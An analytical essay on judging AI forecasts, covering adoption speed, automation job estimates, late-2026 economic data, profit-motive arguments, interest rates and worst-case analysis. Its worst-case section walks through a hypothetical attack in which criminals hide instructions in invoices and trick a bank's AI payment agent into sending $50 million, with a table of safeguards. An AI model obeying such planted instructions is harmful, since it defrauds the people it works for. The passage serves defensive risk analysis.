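Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes the fullest case for slow effects. They distinguish between better AI methods, useful products built with those methods, and the adoption of those products. Methods can improve very quickly while products and adoption take decades. For example, factory owners gained little at first from replacing steam engines with electric motors. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around production lines, nearly forty years after the first power stations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be even slower in medicine and other areas where mistakes are dangerous.

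In November 2026 they restated their position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they still expect people and organisations to set the pace of its effects. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. A rapid rise in productivity across ordinary firms would therefore be evidence against their position, but another record score on a mathematics test hardly would be.

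The blogger oliviahelens suggests in *AI is Not Normal Technology* that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if so, that isn't evidence about how fast firms will adopt AI. A stronger reply to the essay is that AI that can do a whole job might need much less reorganisation than electric motors did, because an employer could give it the same instructions and files as a remote employee. One commenter on the economists' survey argued that companies can also design new warehouses and factories around robots from the start instead of converting old ones.

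At the companies DX follows, the AI-written share of code more than doubled in the first half of 2026, which is some evidence of fast adoption. But AI spreads unusually easily in programming, because programmers like new tools and can test the results right away. Equally fast change in hospitals, builders or local governments would be stronger evidence.

### The 47% of jobs at risk

*The Future of Employment*, published in 2013 by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, is the most famous forecast about automation and jobs, though they didn't mean it as a forecast of job losses. It estimated how easily computers could take over 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne judged 70 of the occupations by hand with a group of machine-learning researchers, then used a statistical model to extend those judgements to the rest, based on features such as how much originality, persuasion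 or dexterity a job needs. Occupations with at least a 70% probability of being automatable employed 47% of American workers.

Frey and Osborne thought it might become technically possible to automate nearly half of US jobs within a decade or two. They did not try to predict how many jobs would be lost, which would also depend on wages, regulation and demand. Newspapers and politicians nevertheless repeated the figure as a prediction that nearly half of all jobs would disappear within twenty years.

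The estimate also depended on the method. In a 2016 study for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks individual workers reported doing and put only 9% of American jobs at high risk. Many people in "automatable" occupations spend part of their day on things a computer can't easily do.

Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations has also held up unevenly. They gave applications software developers about a 4% chance of being automatable and heavy truck drivers a 79% chance. By 2026, AI was writing most of the code at some leading technology companies, while people still drove nearly all heavy trucks.

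Exposure is still a poor guide to job losses. Karger and colleagues found no relationship between a newer measure of exposure to language models and the occupations that economists expected to grow by 2030. A reader who sees that AI "could affect" some percentage of jobs should ask whether AI will replace those workers, make them more productive, or increase demand for their work.

### The figures at the end of 2026

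Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports the strongest recent figure, which is higher than even the economists' median forecast for rapid AI progress. But it is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate, and the survey asked about five-year averages. If the economy grows at 4.3% in one quarter and 2.4% in the other nineteen, the average is 2.5%, which is what the economists expected. Part of the growth also came from building data centres, which counts towards output whether or not the AI they run makes anyone more productive.

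Productivity is a better test, and its growth looks ordinary. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. This is so far only weak evidence against AI raising productivity. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) cites research on the "productivity J-curve", the idea that firms adopting a major technology first spend heavily on retraining and reorganisation. Statisticians mostly don't record that spending as investment, so the gains appear late.

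Some of the forecasts also predict effects too small to detect in practice. Suppose yearly productivity growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Detecting a change of d points at the usual threshold for statistical significance would then take about (2/d)² years. That is around eight years for Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.7 points, but more than 800 for Acemoglu's 0.07. Years of ordinary growth would therefore be evidence against the larger estimates, but would not show that Acemoglu's was right.

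Employment is weaker than the unemployment rate suggests. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) reports 4.0% unemployment and stalled hiring. Karger and colleagues cite Amodei's 2025 warning that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, a forecast that runs until 2030. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that companies had blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs since May 2023, or about 5,000 a month. U.S. employers normally lay off more than 1.5 million people a month. Companies may exaggerate AI's role to look modern or hide it to avoid criticism, and layoff counts leave out people who were never hired.

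Those missing hires could matter more. Karger and colleagues describe a study that found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Researchers in Denmark found a similar fall among young workers, but that fall wasn't strongly linked to whether their employers used AI, so something else may have caused it.

The share of income going to workers has also fallen. According to the International Business Times, pay and benefits were 49.6% of US income in the third quarter, and 2026 could be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Cheaper machines that replace people could cause such a fall, but in Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business, capital's share rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, mostly before companies had generative AI.

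Nearly everyone expected 2026 to look roughly like this, including many people who forecast explosive growth in the 2030s, so we can't tell from the year's figures who is right. The end of the decade should be more informative, because the forecasts differ more by then. In Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation, income per person is growing by about 6% a year by 2030, while the economists' median forecast is for total growth of 2.5%.

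## What arguments from profit can and cannot predict

Forecasts of jobs and growth often depend on a claim about motives, such as that employers will replace staff with AI to save money. People make similar arguments about safety. Some say no company would release a product that could ruin the company, and others say companies will always cut corners to make money. A profit motive is some evidence of what firms will try to do, but predicting what will happen takes several more premises, which people rarely state.

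Suppose someone predicts that by 2030 most hospitals will let AI read X-rays without a doctor, because it would save them a fortune. That assumes several things:

- The hospital keeps the saving. If insurers respond by paying less for each X-ray, it has little reason to bother.
- AI can read X-rays well enough, and the whole system costs less than the doctors do.
- No law requires a doctor to sign the report, and no rival wins patients by promising that a doctor checks every image.
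- The system makes few costly mistakes, or someone other than the hospital pays for them.
- All of this happens by 2030.

A large saving shows that hospitals would want such a system. It also attracts investment and lobbying, which may help make the other premises true, but we can't tell how much from the size of the saving.

### Why the same motive can produce care or haste

An external cost is harm that falls on people who had no part in a decision, such as patients whose records leak after a software company skips its security checks. A firm that cares only about profit ignores external costs, and competition can make it ignore some of its own costs too.

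Imagine two AI firms competing for $10 billion of profit. Each can spend six months testing its new model or rush the release. If both do the same, they split the profit equally, but if only one rushes, it gets $8 billion and the other gets $2 billion. Each rushed release has a 10% chance of causing an accident that does $40 billion of damage. The firm responsible pays a quarter of that, so rushing costs it $1 billion on average and costs outsiders $3 billion. After accident costs, each firm makes an average of $5 billion if both test and $4 billion if both rush. If only one rushes, it makes an average of $7 billion and the other makes $2 billion.

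| | Firm B tests | Firm B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A tests | A 5, B 5, outsiders 0 | A 2, B 7, outsiders −3 |
| Firm A rushes | A 7, B 2, outsiders −3 | A 4, B 4, outsiders −6 |

A earns $2 billion more by rushing than by testing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both rush and earn $4 billion each, although each would have earned $5 billion if both had tested.

Now suppose the law makes each firm pay for all the damage it causes. Rushing then costs a firm $4 billion on average but brings in only $3 billion of extra profit, so both firms test. Firms switch to testing once they have to pay three-quarters of the damage. Removing the rival also changes the result. A single firm would earn $10 billion by testing and $9 billion by rushing, so it would test even if it paid only a quarter of the damage. People who expect firms to avoid disasters and people who expect them to cut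 corners can therefore agree that firms seek profit, but disagree about how strong the competition is and who pays for the damage.

Full liability stops working when the damage is more than a firm can pay. If the accident were ten times rarer and ten times worse, with a 1% chance of $400 billion of damage, the average damage would still be $4 billion. But a firm worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so rushing would cost it only $0.5 billion on average, and it would rush. Fines and lawsuits do nothing to deter a firm from risking an accident that nobody would survive.

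The firms' beliefs matter as well. If a firm that is fully liable thinks the chance of the $40 billion accident is 5% and not 10%, it expects to lose $2 billion by rushing, so it rushes. With several firms in the market, the most optimistic one is likely to rush first. (Firms that expect to compete for many years might keep an agreement to test, which the table leaves out.)

### Would companies hide alarming scores?

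Some respondents to AI Digest's survey for 2025 argued that companies had an incentive not to report high scores on Cybench, a test of hacking ability, because a high score would make a model look dangerous and attract scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks this reasoning helps explain why the median forecast was too low.

For SWE-Bench Verified, the programming test, some respondents argued from the opposite incentive, saying that companies advertise their scores on it and train their models to do well. The median forecast was too high, so both forecasts missed in the direction the incentive argument pushed them. Two misses could easily be chance, and Epoch AI still thinks the reasons given about the programming test were broadly right. The argument about hacking scores had a clearer weakness, because it was based on only one of the company's motives. A company can also use a high score to advertise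 the model to anyone who wants to find the holes in their own software.

Respondents may also have expected OpenAI to play down the risk that its models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. They thought OpenAI was much less likely to raise its risk rating for these weapons than for hacking or autonomy, but it raised all three. Epoch AI points out that this incentive can explain only a small part of the error, because it also applied to hacking and autonomy. An incentive that applies equally to every category can't explain why one forecast was so much lower than the others.

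Anthropic's actions in April 2026 didn't fit a simple profit argument either. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) says Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A company trying to hide dangerous abilities wouldn't have published that. Anthropic also limited the model to about 40 organisations, which a company trying to sell as much as possible wouldn't have done.

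### Would sales distract companies from automating research?

FutureSearch, Dan Schwarz's forecasting company, contributed to the AI 2027 timeline forecast but expected slower progress, partly because companies might put commercial success ahead of the race to AGI. The AI 2027 scenario requires at least one leading company to devote most of its resources to AI for its own internal use. Schwarz, Phillips and Liptay (2025), in *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines*, doubted that many would, because OpenAI was talking more about consumer revenue than about transformative AI.

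The argument assumes that selling AI competes with using it for research. The two do compete for computing power, but a coding tool can serve both purposes, and its sales can pay for more computers. According to FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Six Months Later* (2025), OpenAI had moved strongly towards consumers with a video app and shopping features, and xAI and Meta were working on chatbot companions. But Anthropic was selling its coding tool, Claude Code, while also using it heavily to speed up its own research.

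FutureSearch counted this as light evidence for its view. That seems generous, because the scenario needs only one company to concentrate on research. If each of five companies independently had an 80% chance of being distracted, there would still be a 67% chance (1 − 0.8^5) that at least one wasn't. FutureSearch's reply was that Anthropic also cared most about safety and was likely to slow down if the risks became too high, but that is a second claim about motives and needs its own evidence.

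The commercial argument also affected the forecast less than its heading suggests. Schwarz attributes the difference between FutureSearch's and the AI Futures team's estimates for superhuman coding mainly to four technical problems.

| Problem | Extra time FutureSearch expected |
|---|---|
| Making large changes to big codebases | 8 months |
| Working without tests or precise instructions | 14 months |
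| Becoming cheap and fast enough | 7 months |
| Unforeseen difficulties, such as getting teams of agents to communicate | 10 months |

These add up to 39 months, and none of them is about companies preferring to sell things. FutureSearch then moved its median from January 2032 to November 2033 to allow for factors outside the model. Lifland made a similar adjustment, from 2028 to 2030, so those factors explain little of the disagreement.

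In its April 2026 review, FutureSearch said the commercial distractions, research bottlenecks and friction with government all seemed "very real", but questioned whether they would slow development much. It moved its forecast one year earlier, from 2032 to 2031. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's progress had about doubled in speed suggests that FutureSearch was right to question this. The forecast is still open because nobody has yet built a system that meets the definition. But the review identifies a common weakness of profit arguments, which is that a company can have a real motive to do something else without it being clear whether following that motive will cause a delay of two months or five years.

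### Tasks that people would gladly pay for

The opposite mistake is to expect AI to do something soon because many people would buy it. In August 2026 AI still couldn't organise a wedding for a hundred guests from start to finish. Cotra wrote on Planned Obsolescence that there was clearly a market incentive, and that the first such wedding would have been hard to miss. Cotra thought AI couldn't do it because agents lacked the reliability and judgement for a real project of that size.

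Small error rates add up quickly in a project with many steps. If planning a wedding takes sixty bookings and decisions, and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it will plan the whole wedding without a mistake only about 30% of the time (0.98^60). Some mistakes, such as ordering the wrong napkins, might be forgivable, but booking the venue for the wrong date would not be.

Cotra was less sure about a child's birthday party. AI seemed able to do every part of it, yet there was no good example of an agent doing the whole thing. An agent might be able to, but only with more setup and computing than anyone wants to pay for, even if they very much want the help.

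Meanwhile, AI agents were settling open questions in mathematics, which hardly any customers pay for. AI companies do benefit indirectly. The results bring publicity, and mathematics is useful for training because a computer can check a proof. But anyone ranking these tasks by what customers would pay would have expected the wedding planner to come before the mathematics.

### Interest rates as a forecast

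Market prices might be a better guide than anyone's reading of one company's motives, because investors lose money when they are wrong. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used them to forecast transformative AI. They looked at long-term real interest rates, the yearly return on lending after inflation. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now, and neither do people who expect to be dead. Either belief leaves less money to lend, so borrowers have to pay more for it. In its simplest form the relationship is

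r = ρ + σg

where r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate. ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including the chance that they won't live to see it, and σ is how much they dislike being poor now and rich later. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Nobody is certain of growth like that, so what matters is how much a mere chance of it should raise rates. Suppose there is a probability q that within T years AI will kill everyone, or make people so rich that another dollar hardly matters to them. A bond that pays a dollar in T years is then worth only 1 − q times as much to a saver, and its yearly return has to rise by about

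−ln(1 − q) / T

Chow and colleagues' main case used Cotra's 2022 probabilities of transformative AI, which add up to about 63% over thirty years. With these, the formula gives a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the thirty-year interest rate. Their fuller model gave a rise of 3.1 points, from 2.8% without transformative AI to 5.9% with it. A 50% chance by 2027 would have added 13 points. The actual thirty-year rate in the United States was 1.6% at the end of 2022, so they concluded that investors didn't expect transformative AI soon. If the investors were wrong, someone could have made a lot of money by betting that rates would rise.

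This is good evidence that investors didn't think transformation or extinction was highly likely, but it doesn't rule out that they gave either a lower probability. A 20% chance of transformation within thirty years raises the rate by only 0.7 points, and a 5% chance of extinction raises it by less than 0.2. Even without AI, the model's rate was 1.2 points above the actual rate. Chow and colleagues reply that the model is better at predicting changes than levels. That is fair, but to detect a change of 0.7 points we would have to know what the rate would have been without AI.

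The link between growth and interest rates has some support. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, found that higher real rates tended to come before faster growth in four countries with inflation-linked bonds. They found a similar link between rates and expected growth in survey data from 89 countries. But neither dataset includes anything like 30% growth.

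By March 2026 the thirty-year real rate was 2.75%, the highest in more than twenty years but still within its historical range, as Halperin explained in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). Halperin thinks this counts strongly against explosive growth in the next five or ten years, but says it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected even 5% growth. Low rates are also compatible with some very short timelines, because an investor could expect AI to outperform human researchers in 2027 but think the wider economy will take decades to change.

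### Bond yields around AI releases

Another approach is to see whether interest rates move when companies release new models. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bond yields around 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. If faster AI progress means more growth or more danger, yields should have risen. Instead, they fell and stayed lower for weeks, with an average drop of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds.

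Andrews and Farboodi compared the falls in yields with the changes around thousands of sets of randomly chosen dates. If releases had no connection with yields, changes this large would occur about 4% of the time when measured over fifteen trading days on each side of the release, and about 13% of the time over thirty. Most of the fall came around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI sooner, and yields changed much less around the 13 after which they expected it later.

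In a standard economic model, the average release would have lowered investors' expectations of yearly growth by 0.049 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over all 30 releases. It is hard to believe that investors responded to three years of better AI by giving up most of the growth they had expected. Andrews and Farboodi also doubt this and discuss several other explanations. AI might enrich people who own shares, while people who buy bonds worry about their wages and save more. Rich investors might put their gains into safe bonds. AI might also make US government debt look safer by raising tax revenue, though the price of insurance against a US default didn't change as this would suggest.

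In economic models, expecting AI can raise or lower interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that a household's wealth when AI arrives determines how much of the automated work it controls, and finds that expecting AI raises rates substantially. A later abstract by Maresca, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes a different model in which growth jumps from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The hidden premise about who gains therefore matters for interest rates too.

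The result also depends on which releases are included. Most of the models in the original study were proprietary. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added models that anyone can download, making 47 in total. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around proprietary releases and rose by about as much around downloadable ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. Björkegren also found no clear difference between releases that brought forecasters' dates forward and those that pushed them back, which was the most striking pattern in the original study. The samples are small and overlap, so it is too early to say which result will last.

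Investors probably react to AI releases, but we can't tell from their reaction what they expect. AI also doesn't seem to explain why interest rates have risen this decade. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, studied the natural rate, roughly the real interest rate once temporary shocks have passed. Many estimates put it about one percentage point higher than in 2020, but its movements in the three days around each AI release added up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

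### Why prices could miss a catastrophe

Markets are good at using information when somebody can profit from it soon. In 1954, after the announcement of the first hydrogen bomb tests, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen 461% and correctly worked out that the bomb used lithium. Traders who had guessed this could sell their shares at a profit within months.

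An investor who correctly predicts human extinction can profit only if other people become worried before it happens. The investor could bet against long-term bonds, since a fund that holds them could lose about 60% of its value if interest rates rise by three percentage points. But the bet costs money to maintain, and it never pays if the catastrophe comes without warning.

Borrowing doesn't have this problem. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of extinction within a year should be willing to borrow $10 today and repay $20 in a year, since they see only a 50% chance of having to repay. But banks limit how much people can borrow, and private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds when Chow and colleagues made their calculations. A few thousand worried people couldn't have moved that market much.

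It is also unclear whether fear of extinction makes people save less. In theory it should, because a dollar that may never be spent is worth less than one that certainly will be. This holds even though, as one critic argues, savings are useful only in the futures where humanity survives, so those are the futures worth planning for. Chow and colleagues found almost no research on extinction risk and interest rates, so they relied on studies of individuals. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised life expectancy. Both results support the theory, but a person who expects to die early is in a different position from one who thinks everyone might.

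Share prices are even harder to interpret, including as evidence about distant gains. Faster growth raises future profits, but it also raises interest rates, which makes distant profits worth less today. At 3% interest, $100 of profit in thirty years is worth $41 now, and at 6% it is worth $17. Profits would have to be about 2.4 times as high to keep the share price the same. Andrews and Farboodi found no lasting reaction to model releases even in the shares of Nvidia, which makes the chips that several of the AI companies use.

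Investors may also overlook possibilities until someone describes them vividly. In February 2026, share prices fell after a widely read essay described a scenario in which AI wipes out white-collar jobs by 2028. Halperin took this as a sign of how far ahead investors look. But if the essay did cause the fall, investors hadn't properly considered a scenario that people had discussed for years.

### Which forecasts profit can support

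Profit is a good guide to what companies will spend money on. On the Mercatus podcast, Halperin mentioned a bond of about $27 billion issued by Meta, and said that AI companies were borrowing heavily to build data centres. A lender or a power company can plan for this spending without knowing whether the investment will pay off. Profit also helps to predict which products companies will offer once the technology works. In early 2025, someone asking how OpenAI could earn more from its hundreds of millions of users might well have guessed shopping.

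Arguments from profit are much less useful for predicting accidents. We would also need to know how likely an accident is, how much of the damage the company would pay for, and whether its managers judge the danger correctly. These arguments are little help in estimating the size of side effects either, because harm to outsiders doesn't appear in a company's accounts unless a court or regulator makes the company pay for it.

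Arguments from profit are particularly poor at predicting when something will happen. Employers would have been glad to automate programming in 1995, so their wish to save money can't explain why AI began to write so much code in 2025. A change in what is profitable is a better guide to timing. If the cost of an AI agent that can do a clerk's whole job falls below the clerk's wage next year, we have reason to expect employers to start using it soon afterwards, though they may need years to reorganise the office.

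## What worst-case analysis is for

Arguments from profit are weakest on accidents and harm to outsiders, the usual subjects of worst-case analysis. Such analysis describes how bad an outcome could be and how it could happen, with or without giving a probability. People often misread the results because a worst-case account may be meant to show that a harm is possible, that it is likely, or that it is worth guarding against.

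Suppose a bank lets an AI agent pay its invoices, and a consultant warns that criminals could trick the agent into sending them $50 million. The consultant can show that this is possible by describing a sequence of events that fits what we know about the bank and the agent. Tricking the agent once in a test would help a lot. To show that the theft is likely, the consultant would need a base rate from similar banks or a defensible probability for every step, as Carlsmith tried to provide for an AI catastrophe. Whether the theft is worth guarding against also depends on what a precaution costs and how much of the risk it removes.

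A harm can pass one of these tests and fail another. A smoke alarm is worth buying even though a house fire is unlikely. A spelling mistake in one of the bank's letters is likely, but hardly worth a second check. People arguing about AI often confuse the tests. A critic says "that's very unlikely" to someone who recommended a simple precaution and never claimed the harm was likely, or a worried commentator points out that nobody can rule out a disaster and then writes as if it were coming.

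### Tracing the path to the harm

A good analysis sets out the causal path step by step. For each step, it lists the conditions that must hold, the existing safeguards, the early signs, and what would break the path. For the bank, it might look like this.

| Step | Conditions | Existing safeguard | Early sign | What would break the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals hide instructions in an invoice | The bank accepts files from strangers | A filter for known tricks | The filter catches more such files | Accepting invoices only from verified suppliers |
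| The agent obeys them | It confuses an invoice's text with orders from staff | The developer's training | It obeys planted orders in tests | Having a separate program, with no power to pay, read the invoices |
| The agent sends the money | It has authority over large sums | A daily limit | Managers keep raising the limit | A person approving every large payment |
| Nobody notices in time | Transfers are fast and final | Fraud alerts | Alerts go unread for days | A 24-hour delay for new recipients |

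Commentators often leave out the conditions a worst case depends on, so readers can't tell whether it could happen at a given bank. If a bank's AI agent has a daily limit of $10,000, it can't lose $50 million overnight, however easy it is to fool.

The analyst should also ask whether the safeguards could fail together. If the filter and the fraud alerts each miss 10% of attacks, and their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If both rely on the same list of known tricks, a new trick could defeat both, and as many as 10% of attacks could get through.

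Breaking any one step is enough, so if the bank can delay the payments by a day, it doesn't have to make the agent impossible to fool, which may be very hard.

### How a good story distorts the estimate

Describing in detail how a harm could happen can make it seem more likely than it is. In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested this on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Both events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, but the average estimate was 0.47% for both and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

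Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. Mentioning Poland may also have reminded the second group of a real danger the first group had overlooked, in which case 0.14% could be the worse estimate.

That can't be the whole explanation, because people make the same error when they see both options. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students whether a man chosen at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55. The second option was chosen by 58%. When the question paired one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, only 29% made the error. The link between age and heart attacks apparently made the combination seem more likely. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people think about how likely the effect would be if the cause were present, and that this raises their estimate for the two together.

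A reader can guard against this by estimating the chance of the outcome before considering any specific way it could happen. Someone who gives a 1% chance that AI will cause a banking crisis can't consistently give a 3% chance to a crisis that starts with a hacked AI payment agent, unless they raise the first estimate.

Scenarios can also make a risk look too small. Tversky and Kahneman warn that scenarios make an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps seem more probable than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. A manager who pictures the agent handling each invoice correctly may therefore underestimate the chance that something goes wrong.

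Tetlock found a related problem when he asked experts on politics to imagine various futures for Canada, including its break-up, and for the Japanese economy. Consultants sell such scenario exercises as a cure for overconfidence. The economics website Econlib (2006) reports that the experts' probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to about 100% before the exercise. Afterwards the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts also raised their estimates for events that didn't happen. The exercise most affected foxes who specialised in the subject, although foxes generally forecast better than hedgehogs.

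Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%, so a scenario rated at 40% would fall to about 25%. This correction is rough, because the exercise may have inflated vivid scenarios more than dull ones.

Tetlock and Lebow (2001), in *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws*, found a similar effect when experts imagined how history might have gone differently. The more effort they put into the alternatives, the more they risked giving too much probability to too many of them. But experts with strong theories were too quick to dismiss near misses, and many experts surprised themselves when they explored a particular "what if". Scenarios therefore seem useful for finding overlooked dangers, but their probabilities should come from somewhere else.

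### Worst cases and profit compared

| | Profit argument | Worst-case analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | What will firms try to do, given what pays? | How bad could things get, and by what path? |
| Evidence it needs | Who gains and who pays, whether the technology works, what laws and rivals allow, and how soon | The conditions for each step and the state of the safeguards; for a decision, also a probability and the cost of precautions |
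| Typical error | Treating a strong motive as proof that something will happen soon | Treating a detailed path as proof that something is likely |

A profit argument can support part of a worst-case analysis. The bank saves on staff if the agent can make large payments without approval, which gives some reason to expect managers to keep raising the daily limit. A high limit is one of the conditions for the theft, but the profit argument wouldn't show that criminals can fool the agent.

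### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for deciding when a precaution is worth its cost. If the precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, and the loss has a probability p, then guarding costs C whatever happens, while not guarding costs pL on average. Guarding is therefore cheaper when

p > C / L

If it costs the bank $1 million a year to have people approve large payments, and the theft would cost $50 million, the threshold is 1/50, or 2% a year. If informed people's estimates run from 3% to 10%, all of them are above the threshold, so the bank can hire the staff without settling on an exact probability. The consultant doesn't have to show that the theft is likely.

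The simple rule applies only if the precaution always works. If it removes only a share e of the risk, the threshold rises to C/(eL), so an approval process that stops half of such thefts is worthwhile only if the probability of theft without it is above 4%.

The rule also treats losing $50 million as fifty times as bad as losing $1 million. But a $50 million loss would ruin a bank that has only $40 million, so that bank might sensibly guard against the theft even if the chance of it is only 1%. *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) gives an example in which a hazard such as a freeze occurs on one day in thirty, and protection costs a tenth of the loss. With a fairly good forecasting system, someone who wants the lowest average loss should accept false alarms on about 8% of the days without a freeze, while someone who mainly wants to avoid a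 very bad month should accept them on about 23%.

The bank could also wait for more evidence. According to *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020), that choice should depend on the benefit of deciding now and on how much forecasts are likely to improve. Suppose the bank puts the chance of the theft at 5%, and could hire the staff in a hurry for $3 million if it saw an early sign. If the sign comes in time, the bank pays $3 million instead of losing $50 million. Waiting is then cheaper on average than paying $1 million now only if a coming theft has at least a 64% chance of giving a sign in time. An argument for waiting therefore needs evidence that such a sign is likely enough.

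### When a false alarm was still right

If a bank faces a 5% chance of theft in a given year, it is right to guard against it, even though 95% of the time there would have been no theft anyway. An uneventful year therefore doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake.

Roulston and Smith apply the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. When six villagers run to help him, each loses an hour's work worth $10, so C is $60. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, so L is $600. The boy should therefore call whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10%. Up to 90% of his calls could then be false, and the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three false alarms.

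Real people stop listening too, which affects when it makes sense to warn them. Roulston and Smith illustrate this by assuming that 60% of the villagers will respond if the boy calls only when the chance of a wolf is at least 60%, and that only 10% will respond if he calls whenever the chance is at least 10%. If responding costs very little and every level of probability is equally common, the best threshold for calling is 1/√3, or about 58%. Britain's severe weather service used 60% for its early warnings. But for rare events and a very impatient public, raising the threshold reduces the average cost by less than 5%, because forecasts confident enough to get a response are very rare.

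It seems better for someone warning about AI to publish a 5% risk, together with the cost of the precaution against it, than to leave it out. They might therefore be tempted to omit it so that people believe them about a 60% risk, but readers could then assume the smaller risk doesn't exist.

None of this should excuse a commentator whose warnings are always wrong. The Australian weather research centre CAWCR gives a formula for the average cost of following a series of warnings. The total cost is

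C × (hits + false alarms) + L × misses

Imagine 1,000 software updates, ten of which contain a serious flaw. Extra testing costs 1 unit per update and always finds any serious flaw. A flaw that gets through costs 50 units. Two people, Ana and Ben, say which updates to test.

| Policy | Updates tested | Flaws caught | Flaws missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 500 |
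| Test everything | 1,000 | 10 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Follow Ana | 100 | 6 | 4 | 300 |
| Follow Ben | 400 | 7 | 3 | 550 |

Of Ana's 100 warnings, 94 are wrong, yet following them saves 200 units compared with testing nothing. Ben catches one more flaw than Ana, but following his warnings is worse than testing nothing. Following warnings is better than doing nothing only if the share that come true is above C/L, which is 2% here. Ana's share is 6% and Ben's is 1.75%. Following warnings is better than always taking precautions only if the harm occurs in less than C/L of the cases without a warning.

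This standard is harder to meet for the most extreme events. Stephenson points out that forecasting systems usually catch a smaller share of rarer events. Once events are rare enough, such a system has to warn much less often than they occur to do better on average than ignoring the danger.

Besides a probability and a deadline, the scorer needs a written record, made beforehand, of the precaution and the expected harm. Otherwise, someone can defend any false alarm by saying that the stakes were high. But only a long run of false alarms counts against a forecaster. If the forecaster gave each of a series of unrelated dangers a 10% chance, it takes 29 false alarms in a row to suggest, by the usual 5% standard, that the probabilities were too high. At 2% each, it takes about 150.

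The scorer should also look for harms that the precaution stopped. If the bank's staff reject a fraudulent $50 million payment, the warning counts as a hit, even though the bank lost no money.

### Can estimates of extinction risk guide policy?

Nobody can score a series of warnings about human extinction, so people disagree about whether governments should use estimates of its probability. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't. They list three ways to justify a probability: past cases, a reliable model, or the forecaster's own judgement.

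Scientists can use past cases and a model to estimate the risk from asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, which lets them estimate how often large ones occur, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to cause a global collapse of farming. For AI there are no comparable cases and no tested model of how people might lose control, so forecasters have to rely on judgement, and their judgements vary enormously. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The experts' median was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

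Narayanan and Kapoor argue on political grounds that a government owes people a reason when it limits their freedom, and that a forecaster's unexplained number doesn't count as one. They are thinking particularly of restrictions on AI models that anyone can download, which would burden some companies and users far more than others.

They also argue that a good track record can't show whether a forecaster exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion forecasts for Brier scores to show that the other is better. But in this example the two forecasters answer different questions from each other, and only one question in a hundred is about a rare event. A few hundred questions about rare events alone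 would show the difference, but nobody has that many about events that resemble extinction by AI.

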